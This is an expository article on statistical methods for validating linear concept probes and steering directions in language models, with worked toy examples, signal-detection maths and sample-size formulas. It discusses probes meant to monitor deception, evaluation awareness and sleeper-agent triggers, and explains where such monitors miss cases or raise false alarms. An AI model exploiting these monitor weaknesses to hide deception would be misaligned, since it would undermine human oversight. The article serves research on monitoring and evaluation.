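# Statistical standards for concept probes and steering directions

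## Probes, steering directions and the claims made from them

A concept probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts from the numbers inside a language model whether a concept, such as deception or awareness of being tested, is present. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's internal numbers while it runs, to push its output towards or away from the concept. Both methods are based on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and researchers often use the same direction for both.

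Interest in these tools has grown because a model's visible text may not be enough to supervise it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), a post from the AI developer Anthropic, gives reasons to expect that outputs alone will become less informative: Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A probe does not depend on what the model writes, but the primer warns that the field poorly understands how well many monitoring techniques work.

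Google already runs probes in Gemini to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed them, in which Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best of these performed about as well as a second language model that classified every prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because probes reuse activations that the monitored model already computes. Cyberattack requests are hard to detect because an attacker's prompt can look much like a defender's. If a probe's direction tracks security vocabulary instead of attacks, the product will refuse legitimate requests from defenders.

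### What the numbers are

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually has several thousand entries in current models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which modifies them. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations more loosely as the long lists of numbers between the words that go in and the words that come out.

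Each layer of a transformer, the standard design, has two parts. One is a set of attention heads working in parallel. For every token position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions available to it, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. That is how the vector at the end of a sentence comes to depend on words at the beginning. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it:

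$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the heads have added their output but before the MLP has. The running total is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals). A researcher can take activations from the residual stream at any layer or from the output of any single head, so a large model has thousands of places to look.

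Researchers look for directions in activations, rather than reading individual entries, because single entries tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. The residual stream also has no preferred axes, so a concept may lie along any mixture of them. The linear representation hypothesis is that these mixtures, called directions, are a good unit for describing what the network represents. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts, and they list counterexamples. They also discuss the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than their vectors have entries. If so, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a score along one of them will slightly reflect many others.

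### Building a direction

Take an invented network whose activations have only two numbers, and 32 answers from it, 16 deceptive and 16 honest. The activations fall on four points:

| Activation | Deceptive answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 9 |
| (4, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 4) | 1 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 9 | 3 |

The simplest method takes the difference of class means. The deceptive answers average (3, 2.5) and the honest ones (1, 1.5), so the direction is $v = (2, 1)$. The score of an activation $(h_1, h_2)$ is its dot product with the direction, $2h_1 + h_2$. The four points score 0, 8, 4 and 12, in the order of the table. The deceptive average scores 8.5 and the honest average 3.5. A threshold halfway between them, at 6, flags 12 of the 16 deceptive answers and 4 of the 16 honest ones.

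People use this recipe with very little data. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published, the speaker says a result on models' awareness of being evaluated came from subtracting activations on a single pair of prompts.

Logistic regression starts from the prediction task instead. It turns a weighted sum into a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

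and chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the sum over examples of $-\ln p$ for the deceptive ones and $-\ln(1-p)$ for the honest ones. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most. On the 32 answers the best fit is $w = (0.55, 0)$ and $b = -1.10$. The second weight is zero because the second number adds nothing once the first is known: where the first is 4, three quarters of the answers are deceptive, and where it is 0, one quarter are, whatever the second happens to be. The difference of means gives the second number some weight anyway, because it tends to be high when the first is high.

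These two directions lie 27 degrees apart, but they classify all 32 answers identically when the thresholds are a score of 6 and a probability of one half. Good detection does not determine a direction in real models either. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports on probes for harmful requests in four model families. A probe trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC (the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) on two successors of that model, although the safety direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees in both.

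Real text yields one activation per token, so a probe also needs a rule for combining them. The basic linear probe in Kramár and colleagues averages the dot product over all tokens in the prompt; other researchers use only the last token. Real activations also have far more entries than the toy example. With thousands of entries and a few hundred examples, some direction will nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a probe should be judged only on fresh examples.

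### Adding the direction back

A researcher steers a model by replacing the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at a chosen layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and letting the remaining layers compute from the altered vector. In the toy network, $\alpha = 1$ moves the average honest activation, (1, 1.5), onto the average deceptive one, (3, 2.5). Setting $\alpha = 2$ moves it to (5, 3.5), beyond any activation in the data, and a negative $\alpha$ moves it in the opposite direction.

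Steering along $v$ always raises the probe's own score by $\alpha$ times the squared length of $v$. Here that is 5 points for each unit of $\alpha$, which takes the first case from 3.5 to 8.5. The same formula would hold for a direction drawn at random, so evidence has to come from what the model then writes. The method used to compute the direction also matters. Steering along the logistic-regression direction changes only the first number, while steering along $v$ changes both. If the second number reflects something else, such as a hostile tone, steering along $v$ shifts the tone along with the deception.

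### Four statistical terms

Suppose the toy probe, with its threshold fixed in advance, classifies 24 of 32 fresh answers correctly. The null hypothesis is the dull explanation that a researcher hopes to rule out, in this case that the probe does no better than a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. A fair coin comes up heads 24 or more times in 32 with probability 0.0035, so luck is a poor explanation. (This is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which is how people often misread it.)

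A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. For a probe with 24 out of 32 correct, the Wilson formula, a standard one for proportions, gives an accuracy between 58% and 87%, so the probe could be nearly useless or fairly good.

Effect size is how large the difference is, here 25 percentage points above chance. For probe scores, researchers often express it as an AUROC or as d′, the distance between the two class means in units of their common standard deviation. A small p-value does not imply a large effect. A probe that gets 5,200 of 10,000 answers right is only 2 percentage points above chance, but its p-value is about 0.00003, a hundred times smaller than the toy probe's.

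### Five things "real" can mean

Showing that a probe performs better than chance leaves most of the interesting questions open. Someone who calls a deception direction real may mean that the concept can be decoded from activations above chance, that the model computes it, that the score measures deception rather than a correlate, that the model uses the direction, or that the direction is accurate enough to act on. These claims need different evidence, and establishing one does not establish the others.

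Decoding is the easiest claim to show. It requires detection statistics on fresh examples, with intervals, and a comparison with the same procedure run on random labels, since a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy on noise. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for hidden triggers in "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They took a difference of means between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The questions did not have to relate to the trigger, yet the resulting score identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a fairly modest explanation, which was that triggered and ordinary inputs are so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them.

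The words of the prompt enter the residual stream at the first step, so a probe for harmful requests might succeed by detecting words like "explosive", even if the network has worked out nothing about the request. The relevant comparisons are with a classifier that has only the words as input and with untrained networks of the same design. Testing on prompts whose wording does not predict the concept also helps. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared its probes with a classifier that used only the words. The probes clearly did better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of their advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts.

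Even when a direction tracks a concept that the network computes, that concept may differ from the direction's label. Suppose the second number in the toy example measures hostile tone, and a new answer falls at (1, 5), so it is very hostile but has a low first number. Its difference-of-means score is 7, which is over the threshold, while logistic regression puts the probability of deception at 37%. Logistic regression could discount tone only because the two numbers differed in 8 of the 32 training answers, those at (4, 0) and (0, 4). Without those eight, every answer would be at (0, 0) or (4, 4), and no fitting method could determine which number matters. Evidence about what a direction represents therefore comes mostly from building data that varies the concept and its likely correlates separately, and from checking agreement with other measures of the same concept. A direction that tracks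 deception as a subject of the text also does not necessarily track whether the model itself is being deceptive.

Whether the model uses a direction is a causal question, and no accuracy figure settles it, since activations can hold leftovers that no later layer draws on. Researchers have to intervene. They can steer, or swap the component along the direction between two inputs (activation patching), or remove the component and see whether behaviour changes (amnesic probing). Removal subtracts the activation's projection onto the direction:

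$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

For the activation (4, 4) this gives (−0.8, 1.6), which scores zero. But the four points of the toy example remain distinct after the subtraction, so a nonlinear classifier could recover everything the activations held about deception. Erasure in real networks can be incomplete in the same way, or damage other concepts. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged behaviour after erasure does not prove the information went unused, because the network may have redundant routes. They also say that a direction that steers behaviour, such as the known one for refusing requests, need not be the only representation of the concept.

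A probe used as a monitor doesn't need proof that the model uses the information the probe detects. It has to flag enough of the bad cases and few enough of the good ones, at a threshold fixed beforehand, on the traffic it will meet in use. How many errors are tolerable depends on how common the bad cases are and how much harm each kind of error does. Many probes that pass easier tests have trouble meeting these requirements. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and that on the independent prompts the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. They set their thresholds on one collection of prompts and tested on deliberately different ones, including long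 conversations, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and automated attacks.

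## How well a direction separates two classes, and how much data shows it

The scores that a probe gives to deceptive and honest answers nearly always overlap, so any threshold will misclassify some answers. Radar engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem in the 1950s. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who watches a varying voltage for a set interval and must decide whether it came from noise alone or from a signal plus noise. Psychologists then applied the theory to perception and memory. It also applies to probes, with deceptive answers as the signal and honest ones as the noise.

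### Two distributions and a threshold

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a standard account of how an observer detects a signal. The observer's evidence has one distribution when the signal is present and another when it is absent, and the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a criterion. For a probe, the evidence is the score and the criterion is the threshold. The paper's "hit rate" is recall, and its "false-alarm rate" is the false positive rate.

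In their worked example, noise scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, signal scores have mean 2 and the same standard deviation, and the criterion is 0.5. About 93% of signals exceed it, and so does 31% of the noise. A higher criterion lowers both figures and a lower one raises both. To raise recall and lower the false positive rate at once, the two distributions have to overlap less. In symbols, the d′ of the previous section is

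$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}$$

with $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the positive and negative means and $\sigma$ for the common standard deviation. In the example d′ is 2. If both distributions are normal with equal variance, a single pair of rates is enough to recover it. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$, and $z(p)$ for its inverse. Then d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate), which here is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2.

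Plain accuracy depends on both the quality of the direction and the choice of threshold. With d′ = 2 and equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, a threshold midway between the means classifies 84% of answers correctly. A threshold at the honest mean catches 98% of the deceptive answers but flags half the honest ones, so accuracy falls to 74% even though the direction is the same. Radiologists had this problem in the 1940s, when they found that different readers sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this was partly because the readers used different thresholds.

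The formula for d′ breaks down when a probe makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) is infinite. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases in each class. Suppose a probe flags all 50 deceptive answers and 1 of 50 honest ones. The corrected d′ is 4.2, but it would be 5.1 with the same rates on 500 answers of each kind. Both figures depend heavily on the correction, so a very large d′ from a small test set mostly means that the test set was too small or too easy.

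### From d′ to AUROC and recall

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. AUROC is the area under this curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that this area equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, whatever the shapes of the two classes' score distributions.

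So we can compute AUROC by counting pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. The toy probe in the previous section scored 16 answers of each kind, which makes 256 pairs. The deceptive answer scores higher in 162 pairs, and the two answers tie in 60, each of which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (162 + 30) / 256 = 0.75.

For normal scores with equal variance there is a shortcut. Scale the scores so that the honest ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest score is then normal with mean d′ and variance 2, and AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

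$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Recall at a chosen false positive rate $f$ takes two steps. The threshold has to leave a share $f$ of the honest scores above it, so it sits at $z(1-f)$. The deceptive scores are centred on d′, so the share of them above that threshold is

$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left(d' - z(1-f)\right)$$

For a false positive rate of 1%, $z(0.99)$ is 2.33. With d′ = 2, recall is Φ(−0.33), or 37%.

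| d′ | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | Recall at 1% | Recall at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3.29 | 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An AUROC of 0.92 sounds good, but a monitor with that AUROC misses nearly two thirds of deceptive answers if it may flag only 1% of honest ones. The difference between 0.92 and 0.99 looks small and more than doubles recall. Catching 90% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 0.1% would take a d′ of about 4.4, which is an AUROC of 0.999. (Whether 0.1% is strict enough depends on how rare deception is, a matter for the section on base rates.)

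For normal scores with equal variance, d′ is the same as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Cohen's verbal labels don't transfer well to probes. He called 0.8 a large effect, and in a psychology experiment it often is, but a probe with d′ = 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.71 and detects 6% of positives at a 1% false positive rate.

### Unequal spreads and heavy tails

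The shortcut formulas depend on the shape of the score distributions. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, checked that shape in data from perception and memory experiments, medical imaging, information retrieval, weather forecasting, aptitude tests and lie detection. He plotted z(recall) against z(false positive rate). If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the negatives divided by that of the positives. Straight lines fitted well in nearly all cases, but the slopes mostly ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, whereas equal variance requires a slope of 1.

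That range of slopes makes a large difference to recall at low false positive rates. At an AUROC of 0.92, recall at 1% false positives is 66% if the deceptive scores are twice as spread out as the honest ones (slope 0.5), 37% if the spreads are equal, and 17% if the honest scores are one and a half times as spread out (slope 1.5). In one of Swets's medical examples, radiologists reading CT scans for brain lesions had an AUROC of 0.97 with a slope of 0.61. The equal-variance formula would give them 63% recall at 1% false positives, while the fitted line gives 78%.

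Swets analysed a laboratory study of polygraph lie detection in which 15 people carried out a mock crime, 15 did not, and six interpreters rated their records. The pooled AUROC was about 0.75 and the slope was about 0.95, so the two classes had nearly equal spreads. But the straight line fitted badly at the ends, including the low end where a monitor has to operate, possibly because there were so few observations.

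Heavy tails are a worse problem because they barely change summary statistics. If scores are normal with d′ = 3.29, and 2% of honest answers (discussions of fraud, say) are then changed to score just like deceptive ones, AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.98 and Cohen's d from 3.29 to 3.07. Recall at 1% false positives falls from 83% to 48%, because the threshold must now exclude half of those honest answers. The toy probe is an extreme case, since three of its 16 honest answers share the top score. Any threshold that flags anything therefore flags at least 19% of honest answers, so recall at 1% false positives is zero, whereas normal scores with the probe's d′ of 1.07 would give 10%.

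To support a monitoring claim, a paper should report recall measured directly at the intended false positive rate. AUROC and d′ are useful for comparing directions and for planning.

### How many examples

AUROC from a finite test set has a standard error, the typical size of its random fluctuation from one sample to another. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for it, where $A$ is the true AUROC and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of positives and negatives:

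$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. These terms account for overlap between pairs. For example, 40 positives and 40 negatives make 1,600 pairs, but each text appears in 40 of them. For planning, $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ are good approximations, though slightly cautious when the AUROC is 0.8 or more. Halving the standard error takes four times the data. At an AUROC of 0.85, the standard error is 0.044 with 40 texts in each class and 0.036 with 60 in each.

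With 50 deceptive and 50 honest test answers and a measured AUROC of 0.92, the standard error is 0.029, so the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 0.98. Recall at 1% false positives is much less certain. Even if the scores are normal with equal variance, it could be anywhere from 22% to 68%.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To show that a probe beats chance, in a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of held-out examples (half of them positive) has to be about

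$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{3\,(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)^2}$$

Detecting a direction with a true AUROC of 0.70 takes about 50 examples, compared with about 210 for 0.60 and 820 for 0.55. The researcher has to choose the smallest effect worth finding before collecting the data.

Comparing two probes takes more data. For the same error rate and power, Hanley and McNeil calculate that telling an AUROC of 0.70 from one of 0.80 requires 158 positives and 158 negatives for each probe, while telling 0.80 from 0.90 requires 110 of each. They warn that a small study that finds no significant difference has a real chance of having missed one. These numbers apply when each probe has its own test set. Probe researchers can usually score the same prompts with both probes, and a paired analysis of those scores has much more power.

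A p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence even when nobody has searched for it. If a study has 80% power, only about a quarter of its significant results should fall between 0.01 and 0.05, and about two fifths should be below 0.001. If a paper's significant p-values cluster around 0.02, its experiments probably had low power and some luck, or the researchers tried several analyses. In replications of psychology studies, main effects with original p-values at or below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. Participants in psychology studies are expensive, but running another thousand prompts through a model usually costs little, so there is rarely a good reason to stop at 0.02.

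Estimating false positive rates takes the largest samples. If a probe's true false positive rate is $p$, the probability that it raises no false alarms on $n$ independent honest answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence bound of $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. No false alarms on 3,000 independent honest answers therefore bounds the rate below about 0.1%, while none on 100 only bounds it below about 3%. A few false alarms leave more uncertainty than people tend to expect. Three in 3,000 gives an estimate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval is roughly 0.02% to 0.29%.

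The rule applies only to a threshold chosen beforehand, because placing the threshold just above the highest-scoring negative in the test set always gives zero false alarms on that set.

### When only some texts carry the signal

So far, every positive example has contained the thing the probe looks for. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) work out what happens when many do not, for probes of demographic attributes such as gender. Researchers usually test these probes on matched sentences like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", which all contain an explicit marker, but most sentences in ordinary text have none.

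In their model a share $\alpha$ of texts, the purity, carries a marker. The activations of marked texts form two normal clusters with a separation $s$, which is the d′ that the best possible linear probe would achieve between them. Unmarked texts sit halfway between the clusters, whatever their label. AUROC then follows from asking what a random pair contains. Both texts have a marker with probability $\alpha^2$, and the best probe ranks such a pair correctly with probability $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$. Exactly one has a marker with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, and the distance is half as large. In the remaining pairs neither has one, and ranking them is a coin toss:

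$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

If 30% of texts have markers, AUROC cannot exceed 0.755 even when the clusters are perfectly separated. Under the model's assumptions, this limit applies to every classifier, linear or not.

Hai and Li tested the formula on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. On fully marked sentences, all 24 combinations of model and concept had an AUROC of 1.000. With 300 sentences of which 30% were marked, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below the limit. Hai and Li attribute this gap to fitting probes on limited data. They also predicted the whole curve of AUROC against purity for each combination, using only the separation measured on fully marked sentences. Each curve's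 average error was typically 0.015 and at most 0.048.

This agreement is good evidence for the effect of dilution. It is weaker evidence that they measured the separations correctly, because the formula gives almost the same curve for any separation above about 6.6, and all their estimates were above 8. When they fitted the separation to the curves instead, most fitted values were far lower, often around 4 or 5.

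As the theory predicts, nonlinear probes did not improve results on the diluted tests. Across 72 settings, a kernel classifier had a median AUROC 0.068 below the linear probe's, and a small neural network had one 0.015 below.

The same theory gives a sample size. For a weak signal, the number of held-out texts needed is approximately

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\,\alpha}\right)^2$$

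where $\delta$ is the significance level and $1-\gamma$ the power. With a separation of 1, a 5% level and 80% power, this is about 290 texts if 30% carry the signal and 2,600 if 10% do. These are figures for the best possible direction. On synthetic data, probes that had to learn the direction needed a purity 2 to 2.5 times higher than the theoretical minimum. And for very distinct markers the separation stops mattering: with 300 texts, at least 5% or 6% have to be marked for even an even chance of detection.

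Below that boundary, a biased model and an unbiased one both produce an AUROC near 0.5. Hai and Li advise reporting such a null result as "underpowered" instead of "unbiased". The same advice applies to researchers who look for evaluation awareness and find none. With 100 held-out examples, a study has 80% power only for an AUROC of 0.64 or more, and researchers should report that limit.

It is less clear how far the purity limit applies beyond their setting. Their markers were single English words in templated sentences, and their formula assumes that unmarked text reveals nothing about the label. They found that this assumption fails for natural text. Gender probes trained only on marked sentences distinguished stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations in "neutral" sentences, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. This did not affect their own tests, because they assigned the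 neutral sentences random labels. In a real corpus, where labels and occupations are correlated, a probe could exceed the limit by using stereotypes.

Deception also differs in that an honest answer has no marker of honesty. If only 30% of deceptive answers leave any trace in the activations, and the rest look exactly like honest ones, the best possible AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Such a probe might still be useful because, if the traces are distinct enough, it catches those 30% with almost no false alarms. A probe with the same AUROC but normally distributed scores would catch about 4% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%.

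### Tokens from one answer are not separate evidence

All the sample sizes above count independent examples, meaning that one example gives no information about the next. It is very easy to collect dependent examples from a language model. Fifty answers of 200 tokens each give 10,000 activations per layer, but neighbouring activations are highly similar because they share a context.

A simple demonstration used the layer-10 activations of R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, at every token of its responses to 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. There were over 10,000 activations. Logistic regression identified which of the 50 responses an activation came from more than 90% of the time under five-fold cross-validation, compared with 2% by chance. This method divides the data into five parts and tests on each part a classifier trained on the other four. Here the parts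 were random sets of tokens, so every response had tokens in both the training and test data.

Now suppose someone uses those activations to predict whether the model's final answer is correct. Every token in a response has the same label, so a probe that can identify the response can reproduce its training label. Such a probe could reach about 90% accuracy without containing any information about correctness, and it would do no better than chance on a new question.

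Group-wise cross-validation fixes this by keeping all tokens from one response in the same part, so the probe is always tested on responses it has never seen. The right group depends on the claim. If the data contain ten sampled responses to each prompt, the group should be the prompt, and if the prompts were written from templates, it should be the template. The effect on the result varies. Hai and Li compared grouped and random splits on their own sentences and found that random splitting inflated AUROC by at most 0.011. They had paired every context with both labels, so recognising the context did not help the probe. They note that it might help with text collected in the wild.

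Grouping corrects the evaluation, but the probe can still fit the peculiarities of individual responses during training. Using one activation per response, or the average over each response, is often simpler and loses little.

Significance tests need the same care. The effective number of examples, for estimating an average, is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens per response and $\rho$ the correlation between two tokens from the same response. For 10,000 tokens from 50 responses and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 100. At a correlation of 0.1 it is still only 480. The rule of three shrinks in proportion: 3,000 clean tokens from 30 conversations come nowhere near to establishing a false positive rate of 0.1%.

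Pooling measurements across responses can produce extremely small p-values when there is no real effect. Suppose there are 20 responses with 10,000 measurements each, and two quantities are positively related in 11 responses and negatively related in 9. Pooling treats this as 110,000 points against 90,000. If each response counts once, the split is 11 to 9, and a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 20 flips 41% of the time. If the relation were positive in 18 of the 20 responses, the same test would give p = 0.0002, and pooling could not explain that result because the test counts each response only once.

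Repeating an analysis does not create new data. Many probe papers run cross-validation with several random seeds and report the spread. Hai and Li tested their whole procedure on pure noise. When they treated five such runs as independent experiments, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gave a false detection 22% to 37% of the time. Without that mistake, the standard formula still gave false detections 7% to 11% of the time, because the cross-validated scores depend on overlapping training data. They had to widen the formula's standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 to bring the rate below 5%. A single held-out test set avoids the problem but uses less of the data.

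Hai and Li also measured how much judging a direction on the data used to find it can exaggerate the separation. With 300 examples and 768 numbers per activation, two classes with no difference between them had an apparent separation of 3.24, which is an AUROC of 0.99 on the normal formula. Estimating the difference separately on two halves of the data and combining the results brought it down to 0.50.

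### How large is a large effect?

An accuracy or AUROC can be interpreted only relative to the task and the amount of text used for each score. Suppose a direction separates single tokens with d′ = 0.3, an AUROC of 0.58. If the noise in each token were independent, averaging 100 tokens would multiply d′ by 10 and raise the AUROC to 0.98. If the noise in any two tokens had a correlation of 0.1, the same averaging would give a d′ of only 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.74, and no amount of extra text would raise the AUROC above 0.75. The direction is the same in every case. A moderate score on single tokens can therefore be more impressive than a high score on whole responses, and comparing the two directly makes no sense.

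The difficulty of the examples matters as much. In Hai and Li's diluted test, an AUROC of 0.70 was close to the best possible, while on fully marked sentences a separation of about 4 was enough for a perfect score. GPT-2 XL on age and Qwen on gender both scored 1.000 on the fully marked sentences, although their estimated separations were 40 and 8. When a language model paraphrased the templates into more natural sentences, AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, but the estimated separations fell by about half or more, and Qwen's for gender fell from 8.3 to 2.8. A benchmark can't rank models or probes when their scores are at its ceiling, and a probe can lose most of the margin it will need on harder text with little change in its score.

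## Comparing a probe with randomised networks and shuffled labels

A classifier whose input is unrelated to the label gets half of a balanced test set right. Activations are usually related to the label, because the network computes them from the text, whose words usually relate to it. A probe on an untrained network can therefore score far above 50%. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that probes on the step-0 Pythia checkpoint, saved before any training, scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three sets of problems about pairs of numbers. Probes fitted to shuffled labels scored below 0.56 on the same problems.

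The pairs in the test data were new, but the individual numbers in them also appeared in the training data. This overlap probably explains the result, because a linear probe could learn a value for each number from its token and add the values, even if the network did not compare the numbers.

50% is also the wrong baseline when the two classes are uneven. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested probes on whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Always giving the more common of the two answers is right 78.33% of the time, which is exactly what the probes scored on a version of GPT-2 with random weights.

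### Why random networks keep so much

Suppose a layer does nothing but multiply the activation $h$ by a random square matrix $M$. Such a matrix is almost certainly invertible, so any linear probe $w$ on the original activation has an exact equivalent on the scrambled one:

$$w \cdot h = \left((M^{-1})^\top w\right) \cdot (Mh)$$

Real layers are not linear, but a transformer's residual stream still contains the original token vector at every depth.

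Even the token vectors can be random. Give every word $i$ in the vocabulary a random vector $e_i$, and average the vectors over a text of $n$ words in which word $i$ occurs $c_i$ times. The probe's score is then

$$w \cdot \bar{h} = \sum_i \frac{c_i}{n}\,(w \cdot e_i)$$

which is a word-counting classifier with a weight of $w \cdot e_i$ for each word. With a few hundred entries per vector, the probe can't set the weights of 30,000 words independently. It can still give "awful" and "wonderful" opposite signs.

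In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) probed sentence encoders for properties such as the tense of the main verb and whether the subject is singular. An untrained recurrent network that took pretrained word vectors as input reached 89.2% on tense and 85.8% on subject number, where always giving one answer would get 50%. After training on English-to-French translation, the same design reached 89.5% and 90.3%. After training to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it scored below the untrained network on both properties, at 86.7% and 80.7%. The test sentences used main verbs that the probe had not seen, but in 95% of them the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the probe could infer the answer from other verbs.

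*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared random encoders with two trained ones, InferSent and SkipThought, on ten tasks. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train but used older word vectors. Expanding 300-entry word vectors to 4,096 entries with a random matrix raised accuracy on classifying questions from 81.5% to 88.8%. A random baseline's output vectors should therefore have as many entries as those of the trained network it is compared with.

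*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) explains how probes on untrained networks can score well. On part-of-speech tagging (labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on), the untrained network came within 3 points of the best trained one. When the probe was given only 1% of its training data, the untrained network fell below every trained network, and even below giving each word its most common tag. The untrained network was also the best for recovering nearby words, so with plenty of data the probe had probably memorised combinations of words and their tags. Few people refit the probe on a small share of the data, though this takes little compute and can reveal a difference that doesn't appear with the full dataset.

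### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. They called this a control task. Held-out text consists mostly of words seen in training, so a probe can succeed on it, but only by recognising the words and having memorised their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

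Their results were for ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

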